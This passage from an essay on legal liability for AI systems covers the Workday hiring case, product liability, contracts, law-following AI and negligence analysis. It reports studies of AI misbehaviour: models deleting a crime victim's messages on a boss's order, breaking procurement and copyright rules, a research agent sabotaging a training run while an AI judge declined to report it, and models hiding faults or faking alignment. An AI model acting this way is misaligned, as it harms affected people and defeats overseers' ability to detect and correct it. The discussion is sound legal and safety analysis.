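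The district court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied the same distinction when it defined who could join Mobley's age discrimination claim. If an employer tells the software to reject anyone without a nursing licence, Workday is only applying the employer's rule, and the people it rejects can't join. But one Workday feature uses AI to compare an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone rated "low" might be able to join even if a recruiter made the final choice.

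The question is hardest when the software only makes recommendations. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) would decide it by what recruiters do with them. If recruiters almost never override the software, the supplier is an agent, but if they treat its output as one factor among several, it may not be. This test is close to the EU court's approach in the SCHUFA case, and it stops a supplier from escaping liability just because a recruiter clicks "approve". But it could make Workday the agent of one customer and not of another that uses the same product. A supplier would then struggle to predict its liability, and thousands of applicants would find it harder to sue together.

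Applicants may also have a claim against the supplier under consumer reporting law. In January 2026, job seekers sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for recruiters. Chang points out that their lawyers relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law instead of the agency theory. If Eightfold's rankings count as consumer reports, the applicants would not have to show that the company shared in the hiring decision.

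### Can a company control a black box?

Workday's critics and defenders disagree about how secure the agency theory is. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had supported Mobley's theory in an April 2024 brief, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. Chang argues that neither change matters much, because the theory never depended on the Commission. Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, does not define "agent", and the Supreme Court presumes that Congress uses an established legal term in its established sense.

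The ordinary agency-law test requires agreement and control. The alleged agent is Workday, not its software. Agreement is easy to show, since an employer signs a contract with Workday, which screens candidates for the employer. Control is harder to show because an employer generally can't inspect a supplier's proprietary model or watch it assess each applicant, so a supplier could argue that it works independently.

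Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. The employer can turn features off, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. An agent may also exercise professional judgement that the principal has no right to direct, as a lawyer often does for a client. These points answer the objection about secrecy fairly well. But a company can also cancel its subscription to spreadsheet software, so this kind of control does little to distinguish an agent from any other supplier. The argument depends instead on what the employer delegated.

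It is also slightly at odds with Judge Lin's reasoning. She thought it made sense to let applicants sue Workday partly because the employers using it did not seem to control it tightly. The two positions are compatible only if employers have enough control to make Workday their agent, but too little to make a claim against Workday redundant.

California has since adopted a similar rule. Its October 2025 employment regulations define an agent as anyone who performs a function traditionally exercised by an employer, including through an automated system. The agreement between Judge Lin, the state's regulators and Mobley's lawyers supports the theory less strongly than Chang claims, because the regulators finished their rules after Lin's decision and the lawyers had good reason to adopt her language.

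According to Chang, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is not the agent of an employer that runs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer. The agency theory is therefore more useful against a company that sells a screening service than against the developer of the underlying model.

### What the court has decided so far

No court has decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone, or whether it was its customers' agent. Workday denies both and says its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

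In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a collective, a group that each person must opt into. Workday had objected that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. She replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination" was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

On 6 March 2026, she held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims, according to HR Dive (2026). Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that applicants cannot, so this part of the case could fail on appeal. In July, a judge refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

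On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for people who lived and applied outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that an agent is liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is also liable. This could help the applicants considerably, since they would not first have to prove a case against each employer.

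She also let one applicant, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argue that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She had dismissed an earlier version of this claim in March because it lacked factual detail. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubted that screening tools could detect such conditions. The June ruling did not settle whether they can, because Workday had objected only that the applicant lacked permission to add the new allegations.

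More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to break it up and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.

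That comparison doesn't measure the right thing, because most applications fail whatever software the employer uses. A feature that cut someone's chance of an interview from 2% to 1% would halve her prospects, but she would still get mostly rejections or silence from both groups of employers. Workday's point about scoring seems stronger, since someone the AI never assessed has no claim that it assessed her unfairly. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

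### When is software a defective product?

A product liability claim does not require the supplier to be anyone's agent. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from the intended design, as when a bottle is cracked. Software rarely has this kind of defect, since every copy is normally the same.

In many states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that adjusts patients' insulin pumps, and it gives one patient a dangerous dose because a sensor has failed. If the supplier could cheaply have made the system stop and call a nurse whenever a reading was implausible, the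 patient has a good design defect claim against the supplier.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the patient might show that the supplier knew the system was unreliable for people with kidney disease but did not say so. The supplier would normally warn the hospital, not each patient. If the hospital ignored the supplier's warning, the patient's better claim is probably against the hospital.

But product liability applies only to products, which are traditionally physical objects. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after using a guidebook to pick wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a risk score that New Jersey judges used to decide whether to release defendants before trial. A man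 released under this system had allegedly killed her son. The Third Circuit held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because information and recommendations are not products.

These decisions suggest that a system's power to act matters to the supplier's liability too. A system that only gives a doctor a number resembles the guidebook, while one that changes the dose itself is much more like the pump.

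### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the app, its founders and Google. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed.

Judge Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. This distinction is workable for age checks, because a company can add them without banning any subject. It is harder to apply to a complaint that the chatbot should have responded differently to a distressed child, because the response is both words and a result of the design.

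The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, as it protects films and video games, and that its users had a right to receive it. Judge Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. Her ruling left the company free to raise the argument again with more evidence. This defence would be much less useful to the supplier of a system that stops a payment or deletes a database, since the claim would be about an act rather than speech.

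Garcia claimed that Google had supplied a component of the product and helped to build it into the app. Judge Conway let this claim proceed too, which suggests that a model developer might be liable for a defective app built on its model. But a developer that sells general access to a model and has no part in designing the app has a better defence. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury considered whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

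### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside a commercial activity.

Liability under the directive is strict, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product is affected by any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces in an update, or for failing to provide a security update while the product remains under its control. The maker of a defective component, which could be an AI model, can also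 be liable.

The patient with the insulin pump would find it hard to prove how the model went wrong. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the supplier doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if she shows that the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions.

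A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes a defect, or its causal link to the harm, excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The patient then need only show that the defect or link is likely. This would be a much easier standard to meet in Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact, but it may add little in Ireland, where courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities.

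A deployer can become a manufacturer under these rules. Suppose the supplier designed the insulin system only to advise nurses, and assessed its safety on the assumption that they would check each dose. If the hospital connects the system to the pumps so that the system acts alone, the hospital has changed the product's purpose and increased the danger. A court could well call this a "substantial modification", which would make the hospital liable as if it had manufactured the modified product. The supplier could then argue that the defect lay in what the hospital changed. That argument would probably fail if the supplier had sold the connection as an optional feature.

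### Would a stopped benefit qualify?

The directive provides compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, other than the product itself or property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The preamble states that pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

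So a woman who loses a benefit of €900 a month for three months because of an AI system's mistake can't recover the €2,700 from the supplier under the directive. But if an AI agent deleted her family photographs, she could claim the cost of recovering them. The difference seems hard to justify from her point of view, but product liability developed to deal with exploding bottles and unsafe cars. Strict liability for every financial mistake software makes could also expose suppliers to claims of almost any size.

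She could recover more if the lost payment caused a recognised illness. If she developed severe depression and couldn't work, the directive would cover her treatment and lost earnings, but she would still have to show that the system lacked the *safety* people could expect. A supplier could argue that a payment system that makes such a mistake is inaccurate rather than unsafe. That argument would be less likely to succeed if the system had cancelled her health cover and she had gone without insulin.

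American product liability law has much the same limit in most states, so Mobley would have difficulty recovering lost wages if he sued over a defective product. Discrimination law has no such limit, which is one reason his agency theory matters.

The benefit recipient might do better under the GDPR, which allows compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a breach of its rules. She could sue the agency if it unlawfully automated the decision about her, and perhaps the supplier if it made the relevant decision itself, as SCHUFA did.

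The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive could also have helped her. It covered fault-based claims under national law, including those for financial loss or discrimination where national law allows them. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Her claim against the supplier therefore depends heavily on where she lives. French law compensates financial loss caused by carelessness fairly generously, whereas Germany's general negligence rule does not cover it.

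### Who pays under the contract?

Suppliers and deployers usually agree in advance how to divide these costs. They can do this through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses if a particular thing happens. A supplier might promise to cover discrimination claims caused by its model, while the deployer promises to cover claims caused by its own settings. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* advises employers to check their AI contracts for these promises and for their rights to audit the software.

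Contracts also often cap what the supplier must pay. Suppose an agency pays $200,000 a year for a system, the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, and the system's mistakes cost the agency $3 million in compensation. The agency can recover at most $200,000 and must pay the other $2.8 million itself, even if the supplier was entirely to blame. The risk of such a loss gives an agency good reason to test the system before giving it control over payments.

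Chang expects contracts to redistribute whatever liability the courts impose, and Workday already negotiates indemnities with more than 10,000 customers. He is probably right about most commercial claims, but discrimination may be an exception. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a developer had built flats that disabled people could not easily use. The Fourth Circuit would not let the developer pass all its liability to its architect, because federal law gave the developer its own duty and an indemnity would weaken its reason to comply. A court could apply the same reasoning if an employer tried to pass all its liability to Workday, or if Workday tried to pass all its liability to the employer.

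None of these terms binds the benefit recipient, who never agreed to them. If the supplier is liable to her for $20,000, a cap in its contract with the agency doesn't reduce that sum. The supplier has to pay her and then claim under any indemnity it has. Someone who accepted the supplier's own terms, as chatbot users generally do, may be bound by them, but the EU directive forbids a manufacturer from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

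A contract can still affect whether she gets paid. If a small supplier has no insurance and relies on an indemnity from a deployer that has gone bankrupt, it may be unable to pay her. The EU directive lets an injured person recover the full amount from any company that is liable under it. In many American states, each defendant pays only its own share, so if the supplier was 70% responsible and has no money, she could lose 70% of her compensation.

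## Would a well-aligned model need fewer legal safeguards?

An agency that buys a well-aligned model still needs most of the notices, hearings and records that the law requires when a caseworker stops a benefit, because alignment doesn't prevent many of the mistakes these safeguards catch. Some safeguards exist mainly because officials may have aims of their own, and the law could reasonably relax these safeguards if someone could verify that a model pursued only the statute's aims. Some scholars instead want to add a requirement that an AI system can hold power only if it reliably obeys the law.

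### Duties that come from power

The argument for keeping the safeguards is that a duty such as giving notice arises because the state is using its power over someone, for instance by stopping her benefit. The duty doesn't depend on the character of the decision-maker, so even an honest caseworker who has never made a mistake must send the letter. Alignment is a fact about the decision-maker's character, so on this argument, proof that a model is well aligned would not excuse a failure to notify the recipient.

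This is right about whether the duty exists under American law, but less complete about what the duty requires, because under *Mathews* a lower risk of error can reduce how much procedure the government owes. A legislature could also change many statutory duties.

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives a different reason for caution in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026). His main example is an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, but this would hide the fault. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her career, and she knows that before she acts. The agent has no career to lose, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations responsible for it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

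On his account, alignment improves the model's behaviour and liability gives the laboratory a reason to be careful, but neither makes the agent itself fear the consequences when it chooses an action. He would therefore build checks around the agent, such as narrow permissions, permanent logs, a way to undo changes, and approval by someone or something other than the process that proposed the action. The checks should be stricter when the system can change more and when its changes are harder to reverse. A welfare agency would need few checks for a system that adds notes to files, and many more for one that stops payments.

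One objection is that nobody expects an aircraft's autopilot to fear punishment, and the law holds companies responsible for it instead. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but replies that a company's liability has to lead to controls that work before harm occurs.

His argument supports safeguards only while there is doubt about how the model will behave. Fear of dismissal encourages people to behave well, and a model that always behaved well wouldn't need it. The argument about power, by contrast, would apply even to a perfect model. But developers still have doubts about how their models will behave. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported low levels of misaligned behaviour, yet it released Mythos, the less restricted model, only through a trusted-access programme.

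### Caputo's case for less procedure

Caputo, who wants agencies to document their AI systems thoroughly, also thinks that some procedure could eventually go. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials have aims of their own, such as promotion, political goals or an easier day, which only partly match the aims of the statute.
2. Nobody can see inside an official's mind, and she may not know herself why she refused a claim.
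3. The law therefore makes officials keep records and give reasons, and courts review those instead.
4. Developers can shape a model's objectives more directly than an employer can shape an employee's, and researchers are learning to inspect how models reach their results.
5. If these methods can reliably show that a model pursues a statute's aims, the law can drop some of the procedure that made up for not knowing this about officials.

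Caputo illustrates how slow and laborious procedure can be with a recent change to the American limit on fine-particle pollution, which took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation to alter one number. But that rule applied to the whole country. A letter telling a woman why her benefit is stopping takes far less time and work, and it gives her a chance to correct the facts, so the example does little to show that agencies should send fewer letters.

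The third premise explains only part of the law. *Goldberg* requires a hearing before officials stop a welfare payment, and that hearing protects people who depend on the money, whatever the officials' hidden motives may be.

Caputo is cautious about the last two premises. He calls the idea speculative and accepts that a system can be aligned to the wrong objectives or fail to achieve the right ones. A model may also learn to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted, or appear aligned only during training. Alignment research may never become reliable enough. Even if it does, he thinks some procedures should stay, because they let the public take part, make agencies deliberate and give agencies' decisions legitimacy.

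Most statutes also have more than one aim. A benefits law is meant to support people in need and to protect public money, and these aims conflict whenever the evidence is uncertain. Before anyone could verify that a model was aligned with the statute, someone would have to decide how many eligible people the model may wrongly cut off to avoid paying one ineligible person. That is a political choice, and the public has good reason to want a say in it.

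Caputo suggests having AI systems check the decisions of other AI systems, which could cover every case instead of a sample. This would help with many ordinary errors, but less so if both systems had the same fault. DeBardeleben describes a simulation by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and did not report the sabotage, because it shared the agent's objection.

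### Obedience to law as a condition of power

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that developers should build agents that serve the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would cause trouble for their boss.

O'Keefe and his colleagues expect AI agents to do much of the government's work. Human officials hold back from illegal acts partly because they fear prosecution or a lawsuit, and some refuse unlawful orders on principle. An AI agent has no such fear, and will refuse only if its developers have designed it to. Suing afterwards is a weak substitute for refusal because governments and their officials have broad immunity. O'Keefe and his colleagues conclude that deployers should have to show that a system reliably follows the law before using it in high-stakes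 roles, above all in government.

The paper's best example is a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under section 1983, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner couldn't sue it because it isn't a "person". The state would be immune, and the medical staff would have been deceived.

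The prisoner could still try to sue the officials who put the system in charge. But that would require proving what each official did and that the law already clearly prohibited it, which the Michigan unemployment cases showed is hard. So there is still a gap in protection, though it may be narrower than the example suggests.

Another difficulty is that the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI system can't currently break it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares demanding that AI systems follow the law to demanding that cows do. He proposes imposing legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe the simpler option of designing a system to follow the rules that would bind a human in its place. Developers could do this now, without waiting for legislatures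 to decide the legal status of AI agents.

Their term "legal alignment" also covers using lawyers' methods to interpret unclear instructions and using legal concepts to design trustworthy systems. They call it a "lower bound" and say it does not replace the regulation of companies. Caputo was involved in both proposals, which are compatible because a government could require AI systems to obey the law before giving them power, then relax some procedures if the systems proved reliable.

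Someone also has to decide which law a system should follow. It could be the law of the place where the developer, the deployer, the servers or the affected person is. The choice is easy for a state welfare agency and much harder for a shopping agent that deals with sellers in ten countries. O'Keefe and his colleagues would give priority to basic criminal, constitutional and tort law, and are open to letting a system take some legal risk when the law is unclear.

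In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) thinks the law can serve as a "coach" for AI as well as an umpire. He thinks it can help with problems such as "orientation", meaning whose aims a system should serve. If you ask ChatGPT to book a hotel, it should choose a room that suits you, even if another would earn OpenAI a higher commission. It also shouldn't blackmail the hotelier into giving you a discount, even if you wouldn't mind. The welfare recipient is in the hotelier's position. The system works for the agency, so it may not owe her loyalty, but it should still treat her lawfully.

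### Do models obey the law when told otherwise?

A rule that restricts power to law-following systems is useful only if some systems would meet it. Several tests from 2026 suggest that most of the models tested would not, though the results depend heavily on the situation.

The most extreme test measured whether models would obey a boss who told them to cover up an obvious crime. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) put 16 models in charge of monitoring messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee found evidence of fraud, went to meet the chief executive and then sent a message saying he was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the model to delete the employee's messages. The models deleted them in 105 of 160 runs, with ten runs per model. Four models never did, and one of those, GPT-5.2,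 tried to get help for the employee every time.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave 12 models a task closer to everyday office work, buying printer toner for a company under a state rule that favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The models chose certified suppliers between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Counting the rest as violations would overstate how often the models broke the law, because in a third of the conditions the instructions said that the rule was not mandatory.

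When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, 10 of the 12 models always chose a certified supplier. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. These two models seem to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule.

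An urgent deadline and a weak penalty also reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less in conditions that described the regulation without telling the models to obey it. The researchers then told the models that they "must follow all applicable laws and regulations regardless of user request". Qwen 3.5 Flash's compliance recovered completely, but no other model's rose above 45%. An agency that relies on such an instruction to keep its system lawful is taking a large risk.

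The same study gives a good reason to keep records. In 96% of about 6,700 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, so an auditor who read the logs could have found most of them. However, the models that broke the rule least often were not always the most open about breaking it.

An instruction can be unlawful without appearing so. Aithos, which developed the testing tool LARA, gave 12 models tasks that would often be acceptable but in the circumstances broke EU data protection or AI law. In one, a manager wanted to know which employees were likely to leave. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, followed the law in 54% of scenarios and the worst in 7%, according to Euronews' *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* (2026). *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes a later round in which 18 models followed the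 law in 14% to 56% of scenarios.

AI judges decided whether each model had broken the law. IT Brief UK reports that lawyers and other experts spent more than 50 hours checking the results of over 3,000 evaluations. That is about a minute per evaluation, so the experts may not have examined most results closely. Aithos also used only ten scenarios, all of which required the model to refuse, so the results do not show how often models break the law in ordinary work.

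*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) compared 11 models with people at choosing pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the 200 pictures were free to use and half were copyrighted, and the models could tell them apart by reading the file information. With neutral instructions, models and people chose copyrighted pictures at similar rates. When both were told to respect copyright, the models violated it considerably more often than people did. Among models that anyone can download and run, violations became more common when the instructions said not to worry about licences.

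Results were better in *Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, which tested routine corporate tasks, such as editing a document, that become illegal during an investigation or bankruptcy. The best models consistently did the lawful tasks and refused the unlawful ones. But models can also defer too much to rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes models that refuse to help people evade unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. A model with that habit might enforce an agency's unlawful policy just because it looked official.

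Newer models may do better, and all these tests used simulations, which models sometimes recognise. Even so, the results don't justify removing safeguards on the assumption that a model will refuse an unlawful order. A few of the 500 caseworkers in a government office may object to such an order. If one model does all their work and doesn't object, it can apply the order to every case.

### Three systems in one welfare agency

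Suppose a state pays $600 a month to people who earn no more than $1,800 in that month. A woman earns nothing in January or February and $6,000 in March, so she is entitled to the benefit for the first two months but not the third. The agency's policy, however, is to average income over three months. On that basis she appears to earn $2,000 every month, so the agency would pay her nothing, although the law entitles her to $1,200.

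A system that follows the averaging policy perfectly is aligned with the agency but not with the statute or the claimant. Its reliability makes things worse because it never makes an exception. This is essentially what happened in Robodebt. A letter stating that the claimant earned $2,000 in January would let her see the mistake, and a court could then strike down the policy for everyone. Caputo's approach would also catch the problem, but only if the auditors compared the system with the statute. If they compared it with the agency's instructions, it would pass. O'Keefe and his colleagues would want the system to refuse, although it might not detect that the policy was unlawful.

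A different system ignores the policy and uses her actual monthly income. She receives the right amount, and a court would have little reason to take it away from her. This system is aligned with the statute and, in this case, with her interests, but not with the agency. But nobody elected or appointed it to decide what the law means, and if it misreads a statute, it might ignore a lawful policy in 50,000 cases before any official notices.

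A safer system would refuse to apply the policy and immediately report the conflict to a responsible official and an outside auditor. O'Keefe and his colleagues propose that agents refuse illegal acts, which is closer to this design than to secretly replacing a policy. But while refusing to stop an existing payment protects the recipient, refusing to process a new application leaves the applicant with nothing until a person deals with it.

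Now suppose the agency's policy is lawful and its system follows it faithfully, but the system attributes to her the wages of another woman with the same name and stops her benefit. The system is aligned with the agency and the statute, and its goal is to pay her what she is owed. A test of whether it obeys unlawful orders would not detect this fault, because nobody gave it an unlawful order. She still needs the letter and the chance to reply.

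A model could also serve its supplier. If the supplier receives a share of the agency's savings, a model that reliably pursued the supplier's interests would stop too many payments. A certificate that a model is "well aligned" is therefore of little use to a court or claimant unless it states whose aims the model follows and how this was tested.

### Which safeguards could shrink?

Legal procedures have at least three purposes: to make decisions accurate, to control officials and to respect the person affected. Alignment could help with the first two to some extent, but can do much less for the third.

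How much a safeguard improves accuracy depends on why the errors happen. In the earlier example, 80 of every 1,000 benefit terminations were wrong, at a cost of $4,000 each, and a $60 phone call to the employer prevented 50 of them. Suppose bad wage records caused those 50 errors and caseworkers trying to meet a savings target caused the other 30. A supervisor's review costs $40 a case and catches those 30, preventing an average loss of $120 a case.

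If the agency replaces the caseworkers with a model whose only goal is to apply the statute correctly, the 30 errors caused by the target disappear. The supervisor's review then costs $40 a case and prevents nothing, so the agency could drop it, as Caputo's argument suggests. But the phone call is worth as much as before, because alignment doesn't correct errors in wage records. The agency would also have to spend some of the savings on checking that the model was aligned and stayed that way after updates.

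Alignment could help most, or do the most harm, in the control of officials. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders would protect recipients better than many appeal systems do, because it could prevent the wrong before anyone lost money. But replacing staff with a model that reliably obeyed its managers would remove the employees who might have refused, leaked a document or warned a lawyer. O'Keefe and his colleagues argue that reliance on staff who are not perfectly loyal has been an important protection against tyranny. A government that wants very obedient systems therefore needs stronger courts and auditors outside the agency.

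Respect for the person is harder to measure. A hearing lets the recipient speak to someone who has to listen, and giving reasons treats her as someone to whom the government must justify itself. This respect is valuable even if the decision was correct, which is consistent with the Supreme Court's ruling in *Carey v. Piphus*.

Many benefit recipients would rather get the right payment on time than an excellent hearing about a wrong one. An AI system that patiently explains a decision in a recipient's own language may also treat her better than a call centre that doesn't answer, and an agency could reasonably use a well-aligned model to provide much of the explanation. But if her benefit is stopped, she should still be able to take her objection to a person with the power to change the result, because the government is responsible for the decision and a model can't be held accountable for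 it.

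## How does evidence about alignment count in a lawsuit?

Evidence that a model is well aligned helps a defendant most when the claimant has to prove carelessness. It helps much less where the law imposes liability without fault. A model's aims are also weak evidence of what its deployer intended. A company may cite test results to show that it took care, but the claimant may cite the same results to show that the company knew what could go wrong.

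### Negligence and the Hand formula

American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of the precaution (B). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L.

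Suppose a company's AI agent does 2,000 tasks a year with the power to delete data, and each wrongful deletion costs somebody $50,000. The company could have an employee approve every deletion for $100,000 a year. If the agent wrongly deletes data in 0.5% of tasks, the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.005 × $50,000 = $500,000 a year, and omitting the approval step is careless. If the failure rate is 0.02%, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, and omitting the step may be reasonable. The expected loss equals the cost of approval at a failure rate of 0.1%.

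This assumes that the employee catches every mistake. If she catches only 80% of them, perhaps because she has got used to clicking "approve", the break-even rate rises to 0.125%.

A low failure rate justifies skipping only the more expensive precautions. If a separate backup costs $5,000 a year and cuts the damage from each deletion to $5,000, it saves an average of $18,000 a year even with the better agent, so a company without one is still careless.

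Courts rarely have figures this precise, and judges usually just tell jurors to ask what a reasonable person would have done. Jurors must also judge the company by what it knew or should have known at the time. If credible tests suggested a failure rate of 0.02% and the true rate was 0.5%, the company may have acted reasonably at first. That defence gets weaker with each deletion the company discovers.

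Alignment evidence can also bear on causation. Suppose the company carelessly chose the agent with a 0.5% failure rate when a comparable one failed in 0.1% of tasks. The better agent would have avoided about four in five of the deletions, so it would probably have avoided the claimant's. If the alternative failed in 0.3% of tasks, it would have avoided only two in five, and the claimant would need evidence about her own case, such as a log showing that the agent ignored an instruction the other model reliably follows. Some American courts similarly ask whether exposure to a drug or chemical more than doubled the risk of disease.

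### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the harm whichever agent it used. Using the better-aligned agent would cut the average bill from $500,000 a year to $20,000, but it wouldn't give the company a defence. The company would also be liable, whichever agent it used, if it had promised a customer to keep her data safe and the agent deleted it.

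An agent's overall record also doesn't affect vicarious liability. An employer whose driver has had 20 spotless years is still liable if the driver carelessly causes a crash. If a court treated an AI agent like an employee, it would ask whether this particular deletion was wrongful. If the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is right, English courts could not treat an AI agent that way, and a vicarious liability claim would have to concern an employee who set the agent up. The agent's record would then matter as evidence of whether that employee was careless.

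In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate theory if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Even with the better agent and a careful deployer, someone would occasionally lose $50,000 and have no claim in negligence.

### Whose intent?

Some claims depend on what the defendant meant to do. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., were about four times as likely as white applicants to fail a written test. The Supreme Court held that this disparity alone did not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because a violation requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court added that officials must have chosen the policy at least partly because of its unequal effect, rather than merely knowing about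 that effect.

Suppose a welfare agency asks for a model that recovers as much money as possible per investigation. The model learns that people with poor English rarely appeal, so it sends investigators mostly to immigrant families. This serves the target very well, but the target is evidence only that the agency wanted money. The families would need evidence that officials intended to single out immigrants. An email welcoming the effect on immigrants would be excellent evidence. A decision to keep the target after seeing the results would help, but might not be enough under *Feeney*.

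Evidence that a model is well aligned doesn't disprove discriminatory intent. If an official wants to drive a minority out of a benefits programme and the model faithfully follows her instructions, the model is aligned with her, and she has discriminated intentionally. If the agency uses race itself to decide who gets benefits, it has classified people by race, and the court needs no further proof of motive.

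Alignment evidence is more useful when a claim depends on what the defendant knew. Punitive damages, for example, usually require something much worse than carelessness, such as consciously ignoring a serious danger. A company that chose a reliable agent and limited its permissions has a good defence against them, though it may still owe full compensation. The defence is much weaker for a company that had read that its agent tended to delete files and still gave it unrestricted access.

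### Mukherjee and Chang's proposal

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use an AI system's characteristics as evidence of human fault. Under their "Operational Agency" framework, a court would treat how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it predicts consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for care. The court would then map how developers, deployers, users and AI systems influenced one another, and divide the blame among the people and companies.

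The proposal works best for safety design, because courts already ask what precautions a defendant took. If an agent could delete a database without anyone's approval, the map may show who failed to add a confirmation step.

Foresight is harder to prove. An agent's log might record a prediction that a deletion would destroy a customer's files, but if nobody read the log in time, the prediction proves little about what any human foresaw. It is better evidence that the supplier could have made the system stop whenever it predicted serious damage.

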